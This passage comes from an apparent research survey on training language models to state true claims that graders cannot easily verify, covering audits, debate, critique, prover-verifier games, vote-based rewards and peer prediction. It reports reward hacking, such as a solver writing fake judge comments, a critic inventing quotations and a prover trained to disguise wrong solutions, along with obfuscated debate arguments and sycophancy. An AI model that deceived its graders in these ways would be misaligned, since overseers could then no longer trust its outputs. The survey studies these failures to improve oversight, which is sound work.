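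This is strong evidence that a modest number of audits can stop a model from exploiting false acceptances. The method does not help with true claims that the grader rejects, because it audits only accepted answers and its guarantee assumes no false rejections. TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected mathematics answers, addresses those errors. Plesner and colleagues note that their finding about imperfect judges does not count against such rechecking, since they replaced the whole judge instead of adding a second check.

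Random audits can also miss a small category. Only twelve of Yue and Vance's 750 training questions were about former-state capitals that Llama knew. A developer who audited a random tenth of the questions would check about one of the twelve on average, and would have a 28% chance of checking none. Without the reweighting, correcting one verdict would hardly matter, since four rejections out of twelve were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. With the same number of audits, it would be better to check a few questions of every kind.

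Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, address the opposite concern, that a filter will discard a rare valid result before any expert sees it. They limit the share of valid solutions the filter may reject, to 5% for example, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. In their system, OSVerify, one component searches a mathematical proof for possible errors, both in the whole argument and in smaller pieces of it. Another checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects a proof only if at least one error survives this check, so it doesn't reject a proof just because it can't confirm that the proof is right.

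OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs on average than a method in which a model votes repeatedly on each proof, under the same limits on rejecting valid proofs. Training the second component raised the reduction to 57%. On one set of research-level problems, with false rejections limited to 5%, voting caught 35.9% of invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 58.0%. If 2% of proofs were valid, experts would have to read about 34 proofs for each valid one with voting, and about 23 with OSVerify.

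Nie and colleagues built a filter for expert readers and did not use it to reward the model that writes the proofs. The filter also relies on a feature of mathematics, where an error is usually visible in the argument itself. A claim such as "Arbore worked for *Românul*" has no steps to inspect. A 5% limit on false rejections is an average, so a filter could meet it while rejecting every valid solution of one kind, if that kind made up a twentieth of the total. An audit also needs someone who can tell whether the claim is true, and the unaided specialists in *DeepFact* often could not.

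### Waiting for the answer

Some claims can only be checked later. If a model predicts the result of a clinical trial, a developer could store the claim with its stated confidence and calculate the reward once the result is known. The label would then come from the outcome, and a proper scoring rule would work as intended. Nie and colleagues describe a similar case outside training. OSVerify helped another system resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large research area connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. Experts later confirmed the proofs.

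Three confirmations are far too few to train on, and slow labels cause other problems. By the time a trial's results are out, the developer may have replaced the model that made the prediction. Many claims never get a label, because nobody will run the study or find the document. If claims don't affect the score until they are labelled, a model could learn to favour predictions with distant or vague deadlines. To prevent this, the developer would have to fix the question and the date in advance.

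A developer can shorten the wait for answers by taking a model whose training data ends on a known date and asking it about matters settled after that date, provided the answers have not leaked into the data. This rewards good forecasting, which is a different skill from reporting an obscure fact.

The same approach could measure how harsh a grader is. The developer would grade a set of claims using only documents from several years ago, then check the undecided ones against everything published since. The share that later sources confirm would give a lower bound on the share of undecided claims that were true, a figure missing from the Japanese study. The bound would be rough, since later sources can repeat an error, and it would be of little use for subjects that nobody has written about since.

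### Counting by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend two checks that work with any of these rewards. Before training, the developer collects answers that the untrained model gives consistently, or a sample that an audit has found correct, and has the grader mark them. The developer then counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the grader rejects most answers to one kind of question, the model will probably stop answering that kind.

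In their experiments, this count was a useful but imprecise warning. Models lost no more than 12% of the category when their judges rejected at most two of the twelve former-state answers. They lost between 5% and 65% when judges rejected four to six, and between 28% and 98% when judges rejected seven or more. The pattern extended beyond capitals. The researchers ranked each model's known answers by how likely its judge was to reject them. Models refused the top fifth more often than the bottom fifth, by 26 percentage points beyond the difference under random rejections.

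Audited answers are the safer choice for this test because a model can repeat a popular misconception with perfect consistency, and rejecting it is correct. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) applies the same kind of count to languages, using trusted labels to calculate how often a grader rejects correct answers in each one. It reports both these rates and how much they differ between languages, because a grader with a high but equal error rate in every language does not push the model away from any one of them.

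After training, the developer counts how often the model refuses questions it answered correctly before, again grouping the questions by kind. Ten questions of one kind are enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 5% from one of 90%.

Deciding how to group questions into kinds is harder. Of the 750 training questions, 142 asked for a capital, and only 17 of those were about a former state. A developer who counted rejections for all capitals together would have mixed those 17 with 125 questions about other places, most of which the trained models still answered.

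## Can graders be helped to check more claims?

A developer can also keep the penalty for unsupported claims and help the grader confirm more of the true ones. Researchers call this scalable oversight, because it aims to let graders supervise models that know more or can do more than the graders themselves. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people cannot grade well if they don't understand the science.

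With a penalty of L = 1, an imperfect grader is good enough if it accepts more than half of the true claims of every kind. But the help it gets has to favour true claims, because a grader that also accepts more false claims rewards guessing.

### Evidence supplied with the answer

The easiest way to help graders is to have the model show where its claims come from. A link to the Wikipedia page on *Românul*, with the relevant sentence quoted, would have let the annotator confirm Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job in seconds.

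A program can check that a quotation is real. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that had to copy its quotations word for word from search results. A program discarded about a third of the model's outputs for breaking this rule or one of several other format rules.

Passing the check shows little more than that the quotation is real. The researchers warned their raters that a genuine quotation might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". For example, the claim may be that a drug prevents strokes, while the quoted paper shows only that it lowers blood pressure. Or the quoted page may be about someone else with the same name. Somebody still has to compare the claim with the source, and graders make many mistakes at that step too. GPT-4-turbo rejected 32% of the supported claims in one of Godbole and Jia's datasets, even though it was given the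 right document.

The model also chooses what to quote. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the story model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked evidence. A grader who sees only what the model quotes won't see the sources that contradict its answer.

Models can't cite a source for some true claims. A model may have learned a fact from many training documents without being able to name any of them, or it may have reached a conclusion that nobody has published. Requiring citations helps because graders no longer have to find the sources themselves, but true claims that the model can't find a source for still count as errors.

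When a model derives a conclusion itself, worked steps can take the place of a source. If it claims that savings at 5% interest double in about 14 years, it can write out ln 2 / ln 1.05 = 14.2, and a grader who couldn't have set up the calculation can still check it. This only works if the grader can follow the steps, and asking for steps does not guarantee that.

### Human raters with an AI assistant

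*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and colleagues) is the most detailed test of whether evidence helps people check facts. Raters read one sentence from a chatbot's answer, searched the web, and labelled the sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported" or "Disputed". They could also choose "Can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as a wrong answer. The reference labels came from three specially trained raters per sentence and were always either accurate or inaccurate, so no sentence counted as undecidable.

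The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched, picked quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 0.62 or lower, they used the human raters' majority vote instead.

| Who gave the verdict | Correct on all 1,918 sentences | Correct on the 280 doubtful ones |
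|---|---|---|
| One human rater, on average | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people deciding the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The last arrangement left about 167 wrong verdicts, compared with 236 for the AI alone.

How much the assistant helped depended heavily on what it displayed. In a separate comparison on the doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but raters then relied on it too much and did significantly worse than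 unassisted raters where it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

Practice may account for some of the gain, because the raters behind the 91.3% included people from earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing verdicts with confidence scores lowered it. Accuracy also combines false rejections and false acceptances, so the study doesn't show how many more true sentences the assisted raters accepted. The study also used everyday chatbot sentences that trained raters could settle, which are easier to check than a specialist's claim or a new result.

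### Debate and critique

If the model picks its own evidence, a second model can look for what the first left out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, the fullest version of this idea. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever one the judge believes. A critique is a shorter version, in which one model answers, another states its objections once, and the judge decides.

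Debate can narrow a large question down to one the judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces through the function and cites a library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

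Debates between AI models seem to help people judge claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the subject. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

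The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debate had only made everyone guess, that alone would have produced just over half of the group's gain. With only about 90 people in the group, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

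In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, to see which errors a critic prevents. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed its rate of rejecting right ones. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

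A critic therefore mostly reduces false acceptances. On the puzzles, the answering model's own explanation reduced false rejections but also made judges accept more wrong answers. The two could work together, with explanations helping judges accept true claims and a critic helping them catch wrong answers that the explanations would otherwise lead them to accept. Like Gupta and Joshi, Elasky and colleagues regard false rejections as the milder error, but that view is less reasonable when the model can abstain.

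These experiments only measured verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on verdicts, using mathematics problems and a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver earned the share r of the judge's votes that favoured its solution, and the critic earned 1 − r. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, often by writing text disguised as comments from the judge or critic, and its accuracy declined after the peak. Accuracy held up for much longer with a critic.

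The critic is rewarded for every rejection, deserved or not, which is a worry for uncheckable claims. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. A critic trained this way could get a true claim rejected by pointing out, truthfully, that Arbore's own page mentions no newspaper job.

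Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that was for or against the solver's answer. The critic learned slowly, and the method needs an answer key. The solver always had to give a final answer, so the study can't show whether critics would lead a model to withhold answers.

### Flaws that nobody can find in time

Debate assumes someone can point to the mistake in a false argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe how this can fail. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into, say, 200 steps that all look plausible. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong but not know which step is flawed. If only one step is flawed, a judge who can check one step, chosen at random, has a 0.5% chance of finding it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call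 such an argument obfuscated if finding the flaw would take more computation than either debater can manage. The judge must then risk either accepting false claims or rejecting true ones, as a grader must with an undecided claim.

An earlier proposal was to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For the program above, the debater would have to fully document how and why every piece of code works, which would lose most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

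Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each of these a probability. The prover then challenges one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither model can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, and the estimator wins. The paper proves that an honest estimator can match the prover on average without using much more computation.

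An honest prover can win only with what the paper calls a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 200 independent steps are all correct. It is 13% likely if each step is 99% likely to be correct, and 82% likely if each is 99.9% likely. Nobody estimates probabilities that finely, so the argument is unstable. An argument is much more stable if any one of five independent sources would establish its conclusion. The conclusion is 99.8% likely if each source is 70% reliable, and still 99% likely if each is 60% reliable.

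The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This resolves the judge's dilemma the same way support-required grading does. The prover can avoid rejection by finding a stable argument for the same claim, if one exists. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a new definition of stability has since corrected.

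Obfuscated arguments have not appeared in later debate experiments, but Geoffrey Irving, who helped design both the original debate proposal and the new protocol, wrote in a forum comment that those experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train the model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They had noticed that when a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them.

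The method alternates between training two models over several rounds. A small verifier learns from an answer key to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger prover then learns two roles. In its helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it becomes harder to fool. By the end, the prover solved far more problems than before training, and people could still judge its helpful solutions as well as they could at the start.

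It still solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The reward also did something similar to a false rejection, scoring a correct solution −1 if the verifier rated it no more convincing than the average attempt. This gave the prover an incentive to avoid sound methods that the small verifier couldn't follow.

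Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the same final answer. On their test, the solver got 57.0% of the answers right, and 56.9% were right after translation, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

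Both methods need an answer key to train the verifier. For claims without a key, the developer would have to hope that a model keeps writing checkable answers on subjects where nobody trained it to do so.

### A proof that no person had read

Mathematics shows how far help for graders can go. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came with a four-page note and no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

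Mathematicians accepted the proof the next day. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, timed one independent checker at under 28 minutes for the full proof.

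People still had to judge whether one short definition correctly stated the Riemann hypothesis, but programs checked the rest. Experts had already vetted that definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Accepting the proof did not require understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran similar checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. His readable account of the proof, written with the help of AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

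Lean applies support-required grading in its strictest form, rejecting any proof with a missing step. A day before the release, it could not have certified the Riemann hypothesis, even though the hypothesis was just as true then. This strictness does little harm to a model that can supply every step, because Lean then accepts its true claims almost without fail and the model has no reason to withhold them. Because each step is certain, the argument is reliable even at 17 million lines, which it would not be if each step were merely probable.

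### Claims without a proof checker

Lean can only check what follows from definitions and axioms. This covers mathematics and some claims about software, such as that a program always sorts its input correctly. It doesn't cover the claim that Arbore worked for *Românul*. To check that, a grader would have to find a record of it and judge whether the record is reliable.

Claims about cause and effect have no such checker either. A program can check the statistics in a drug trial, but not whether the patients took the pills or whether the result will hold for other patients. There is also no such checker for explanations, like the claim that a karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation, or for judgments about which research proposal is more promising. Checking claims about what a model believes would require a reliable way to read its internal states, which researchers don't yet have.

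Many answers mix claims that can be checked with claims that rest on judgment. In a report on a new tax, a program can check the arithmetic, and a person can check the quotations against their sources. The forecast of how people will respond to the tax remains a matter of judgment, and it is probably what the reader most wanted to know.

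## Can true claims be rewarded when nobody can check them?

A grader cannot look up whether a forecast of how people will respond to a new tax is correct. Some rewards avoid this problem by comparing a model's answers with each other, with other models' answers or with the model's internal activity, rather than checking them against the facts. Such a reward need not penalize a true claim for lack of evidence, but it needs some other way to distinguish true claims from false ones. The hardest case is a false belief that a model holds consistently and that most other models share.

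### The model's own vote

Yue and Vance used the untrained model as its own grader. Before training, they drew 32 answers to each training question from it. If at least 20 of the 32 agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This required generating 24,000 short answers in total, while an LLM judge had to grade as many as 30,720 answers in every training run.

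Models trained on their own votes scored 0.2 points below models trained with the answer key on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs that used votes produced a model that always said "I don't know", whereas four Qwen runs with the NQ-open key did. The models trained on votes refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge. When a model's samples agreed on a former state's capital during training, no outside grader could reject that answer.

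The vote needs a cut-off that suits the model. Yue and Vance measured how many samples had to agree before the shared answer was right half the time. For five of the six combinations of model and question set, that number was between 8 and 23. For Qwen on TriviaQA it was 29, so a cut-off of 20 rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right, and the model scored 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. A cut-off of 27 closed the gap, but finding it requires labelled answers. Nobody can label uncheckable claims, and the wide range suggests a cut-off borrowed from other questions could be badly wrong.

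Even a good cut-off does not filter out a mistake that a model makes consistently. If a model answers "Philadelphia" every time someone asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, the vote marks that answer as correct, although the capital is Harrisburg. When at least 20 samples from the untrained models agreed on an answer to a new question, the answer was right about six times as often as it was wrong, so about one in seven of the answers that the vote rewards would be false.

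### How wrong votes can still teach

Researchers also use voting as a reward in mathematics. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for giving the most common answer among its 16 attempts at each problem. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would have corrected.

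Voting on one problem can only select the answer the model already gives most often, so the improvement must have come from other problems. Each training step adds up the adjustments from 256 problems. In the models Wilson and colleagues measured, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem came from that problem's own adjustment.

Suppose the right votes all push the model in the same useful direction, while each wrong vote pushes it in a different direction. Over B problems, the useful push grows in proportion to B, but the wrong pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √B. Going from one problem to 100 makes the useful push 100 times larger and the total wrong push only 10 times larger.

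To test this, the researchers corrupted correct marks in two ways and compared the resulting adjustment with the correct one. In the table, 1 means the two adjustments point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Source of the marks | Share of marks that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
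| Correct marks with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct marks with errors based on answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct marks with errors based on answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors at this rate left the direction intact, but the same number of errors nearly destroyed it when they followed a rule. Yue and Vance found a similar contrast between scattered rejections and rejections concentrated on one kind of question.

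Training on votes still produced a less accurate model than training with the answer key. When graded on its most common answer out of 64, the model got 74.7% of test problems right before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training with the key. Evidently, matching the correct direction at each step does not guarantee the same result over a whole run.

Wilson and colleagues predict that votes will fail where many people share a misconception, but they did not test this. The danger is probably greatest when one misconception affects many questions. A model that assumes the best-known city is the capital will be wrong about Pennsylvania, Australia and Turkey, and these errors may all reinforce the same misconception. An isolated false belief would do less harm to training as a whole, but other questions would not correct it either. A model cannot learn where Zamfir Arbore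 worked by practicing on other people's biographies, the way it can improve its method for one mathematics problem by practicing on others.

### Asking several models

If other models don't share one model's mistakes, a group of different models should outvote them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this by choosing among 12 solutions that a strong model had written for each problem. Choosing by agreement across different models worked best among the tested methods that did not use the answer key. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it picked a correct solution whenever the 12 included one.

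The paper attributes this success to different models making different errors, and it also measures the minimum error rate that remains because the models share some errors. If five models are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time, and adding more models would lower that further. But if every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, the majority's error rate can't fall below 5%, however many models are added.

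Models seem to share factual errors more often. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models gave no consistent improvement on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which covers question answering and forecasting, reports that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

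Letting the models discuss the question can add false confidence. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of open models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that some reached confident agreement on false claims. How the models were connected had little effect on a group's final view. The paper suggests first testing a pair of models on claims known to be false, to see whether they move toward accepting or rejecting them. This test can rule out an unreliable group, but it does not show that a group's verdict on an uncheckable claim is right.

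### An answer more popular than people expect

A majority can also be wrong when some of the voters know the truth. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence did not help, because both groups were about equally confident.

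The researchers therefore also asked people to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. To explain why this works, they imagine two worlds. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people say yes, and if it is not, 60% still do. People know both percentages but not which world they live in.

Suppose people start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, and treat their own hunch as evidence. Someone inclined to say yes gives the first world a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone inclined to say no gives it a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% and predicts 66%. Only 60% actually say yes, which is below both predictions. "No" is therefore more popular than people expected, so it wins with 40% of the vote.

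The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, turns this idea into a payment. It pays people for accurate predictions and also gives each answer an information score,

log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. For that reason the predicted shares below do not quite add up to 100%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
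|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| No | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

People don't know these scores when they answer, so they have to consider their average score across the two worlds. In this example, a person inclined to say yes expects +0.02 for saying yes and −0.33 for saying no. A person inclined to say no expects +0.17 for saying no and −0.12 for saying yes. If everyone else is honest, both expect to score highest by answering honestly, even though whoever calculates the scores never learns the capital.

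Choosing the surprisingly popular answer also worked with real people. Prelec and colleagues report that it produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge.

This scoring method is appealing for uncheckable claims because a few people who know an obscure fact can outweigh many who do not. If 5% of historians say that Arbore worked for *Românul* and the typical prediction was that 1% would, that answer has an information score of log 5, or about 1.6. But a false rumour circulating among 5% of historians could score just as well. The theory avoids this case by assuming that people would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

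Prelec and colleagues warn that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. If every atlas named Philadelphia as Pennsylvania's capital, nobody would have a reason to say Harrisburg, and predicting other people's votes would not give them one.

### Peer prediction with language models

The truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score a person's report by comparing it with other people's reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted another member of this family to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one answer, A_t, before and after it reads another, A_s. The model that wrote A_s earns

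log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, for instance, its author receives a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. The rationale is that someone who understands a problem can also help predict others' mistakes. An answer that leaves out useful information helps less and receives a smaller reward, which discourages some kinds of withholding. But if no other model mentions Arbore's job at the newspaper, stating it will hardly help predict their answers, so the true claim avoids a penalty but earns little or nothing.

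Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. Peer-prediction training barely changed a Llama model that had not first been trained on deceptive answers.

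In that experiment, one of the four models writing answers had instructions to deceive, and the expert could compare its answers with truthful ones from the other three. The expert loses that comparison when the other models share a false belief. If they all say "Philadelphia", a model that also says so helps the expert predict their answers, and one that says "Harrisburg" may mislead the expert. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover a single model departing from honesty, not models that collude.

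Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward, with repeated responses from one model in place of answers from a crowd. The prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. The model responds 64 times, each time giving an answer and an estimate of the percentage of people who would say "true". The truth-serum scores for these responses replace an answer key.

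Before this training, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user's opinion was added to the prompt. Afterwards it did so on 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. These figures come from one training run and 100 test questions. Still, they suggest that a developer can train a model to echo users' beliefs less often, even without telling it which answers are right.

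The reward trains a model to answer according to its own beliefs, which may be false. If all 64 responses give the same answer and confidently predict agreement, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore doesn't correct a consistent misconception, and it wouldn't correct a human simulator that has learned to predict the grader's beliefs and always gives the same answer. In theory, a model that called every true statement false and every false statement true would score as well as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model being mostly honest when training starts.

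### Rewards drawn from the model's own knowledge

Developers can also look for signs of knowledge inside the model. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, then split each text into claims. They applied a probe to the model's hidden states and removed the claims it classified as false. They then trained the model on what remained and compared the result with training on claims that Wikipedia articles supported.

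| Training data for Mistral-7B | Share of claims supported in new biographies | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, filtered with Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered with a probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe let more unsupported claims into the training data than the Wikipedia filter did, yet it produced the more factual model. In a related result, Wikipedia text performed poorly. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because training on true but unfamiliar claims may teach a model to assert things it does not know. A probe might help by removing such claims.

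However, the probe still depended on a grader. The researchers trained it on labels from an automatic checker that compared claims with Wikipedia articles and counted undecided claims as unsupported. The probe could therefore learn which subjects the checker tended to mark as unsupported, as well as signs of knowledge. For Llama-2, the probe marked every claim in the Wikipedia biographies as unsupported. A probe may also accept a misconception that the model has learned well.

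The trained models' biographies also contained much less information. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 19 supported claims per biography for the untrained Mistral model and about 8 for the one trained with the probe, before counting refusals. Some of this loss occurred because Newman and colleagues shortened the training texts to make the comparison fair. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted.

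Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Baidu address omission directly in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, by rewarding a model for stating facts it has already shown it knows. They draw eight answers to each question from the model before this training and check the claims against Wikipedia. After some filtering, they turn the supported claims into a checklist of facts that the model should include.

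If a checklist has ten facts and a new answer states six of them correctly, contradicts one and leaves out three, its recall reward is 6/10. Its precision reward is 6/7, because precision ignores the missing facts. A second model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, including claims outside the checklist. No search is necessary during training. Li and colleagues report that these rewards balance accuracy and the number of facts better than rewards based on FActScore, which made models state fewer facts.

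This is a good way to stop training from removing verified facts, but it gives much less protection to uncheckable claims. Claims that get the verifier's third label, "not enough info", go into neither the checklist nor the second model's training data. A true claim about Arbore's job that the verifier could not settle would earn nothing for recall, and its truth score would depend on how much it resembled the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted.

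A checklist without the Wikipedia check would include more of what the model knows. It would also include every misconception that the model repeats.

### Training only on questions with answers

A developer could leave uncheckable claims out of training and hope that honesty learned from other training carries over. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains on easier questions with reliable labels, and the developer hopes it will also do well on harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker grader and may become more accurate than the grader. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to draw out a model's existing knowledge without outside labels. Yue and Vance's voting method comes close to this.

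In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models corrected only some of a weak grader's errors. The results on corrupted marks in mathematics suggest that a strong model is more likely to correct scattered errors, which mostly cancel out, than errors that follow a rule.

Reliable labels avoid that problem, and some of their benefits carry over to other subjects. Newman and colleagues report that models trained on one of their three subjects also became more factual on the others, though training on the subject being tested worked better. But all the labels came from Wikipedia, so the tests covered new subjects but not claims that no source could settle.

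Yue and Vance, who found that training with an answer key corrected few answers to new questions, also tested what else a model learns from correct labels. They fitted a simple probe to the untrained model's hidden states, using the same 750 labelled questions, and used it to decide when the model should abstain. The untrained model with the probe scored within 0.4 points of the trained model on PopQA and TriviaQA, and four to six points higher on NQ-open. The labels seem to have taught the trained model mainly how to act on confidence it already had.

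This helps with uncheckable claims because a model that has learned to answer when it is confident can also do so on subjects that no grader covers. But if it is equally confident about a truth and a misconception, it will state both.

Developers could penalize a model for repeating common beliefs by training it on questions whose popular answer is known to be wrong, such as the one about Philadelphia. But the model might overgeneralize, since Yue and Vance's models gave up a whole category after a few rejections. A model penalized for naming famous cities might start to doubt that they are capitals even when they are. It could also earn full marks by predicting what an encyclopedia says, and questions that an encyclopedia can settle would never show whether it was doing so.
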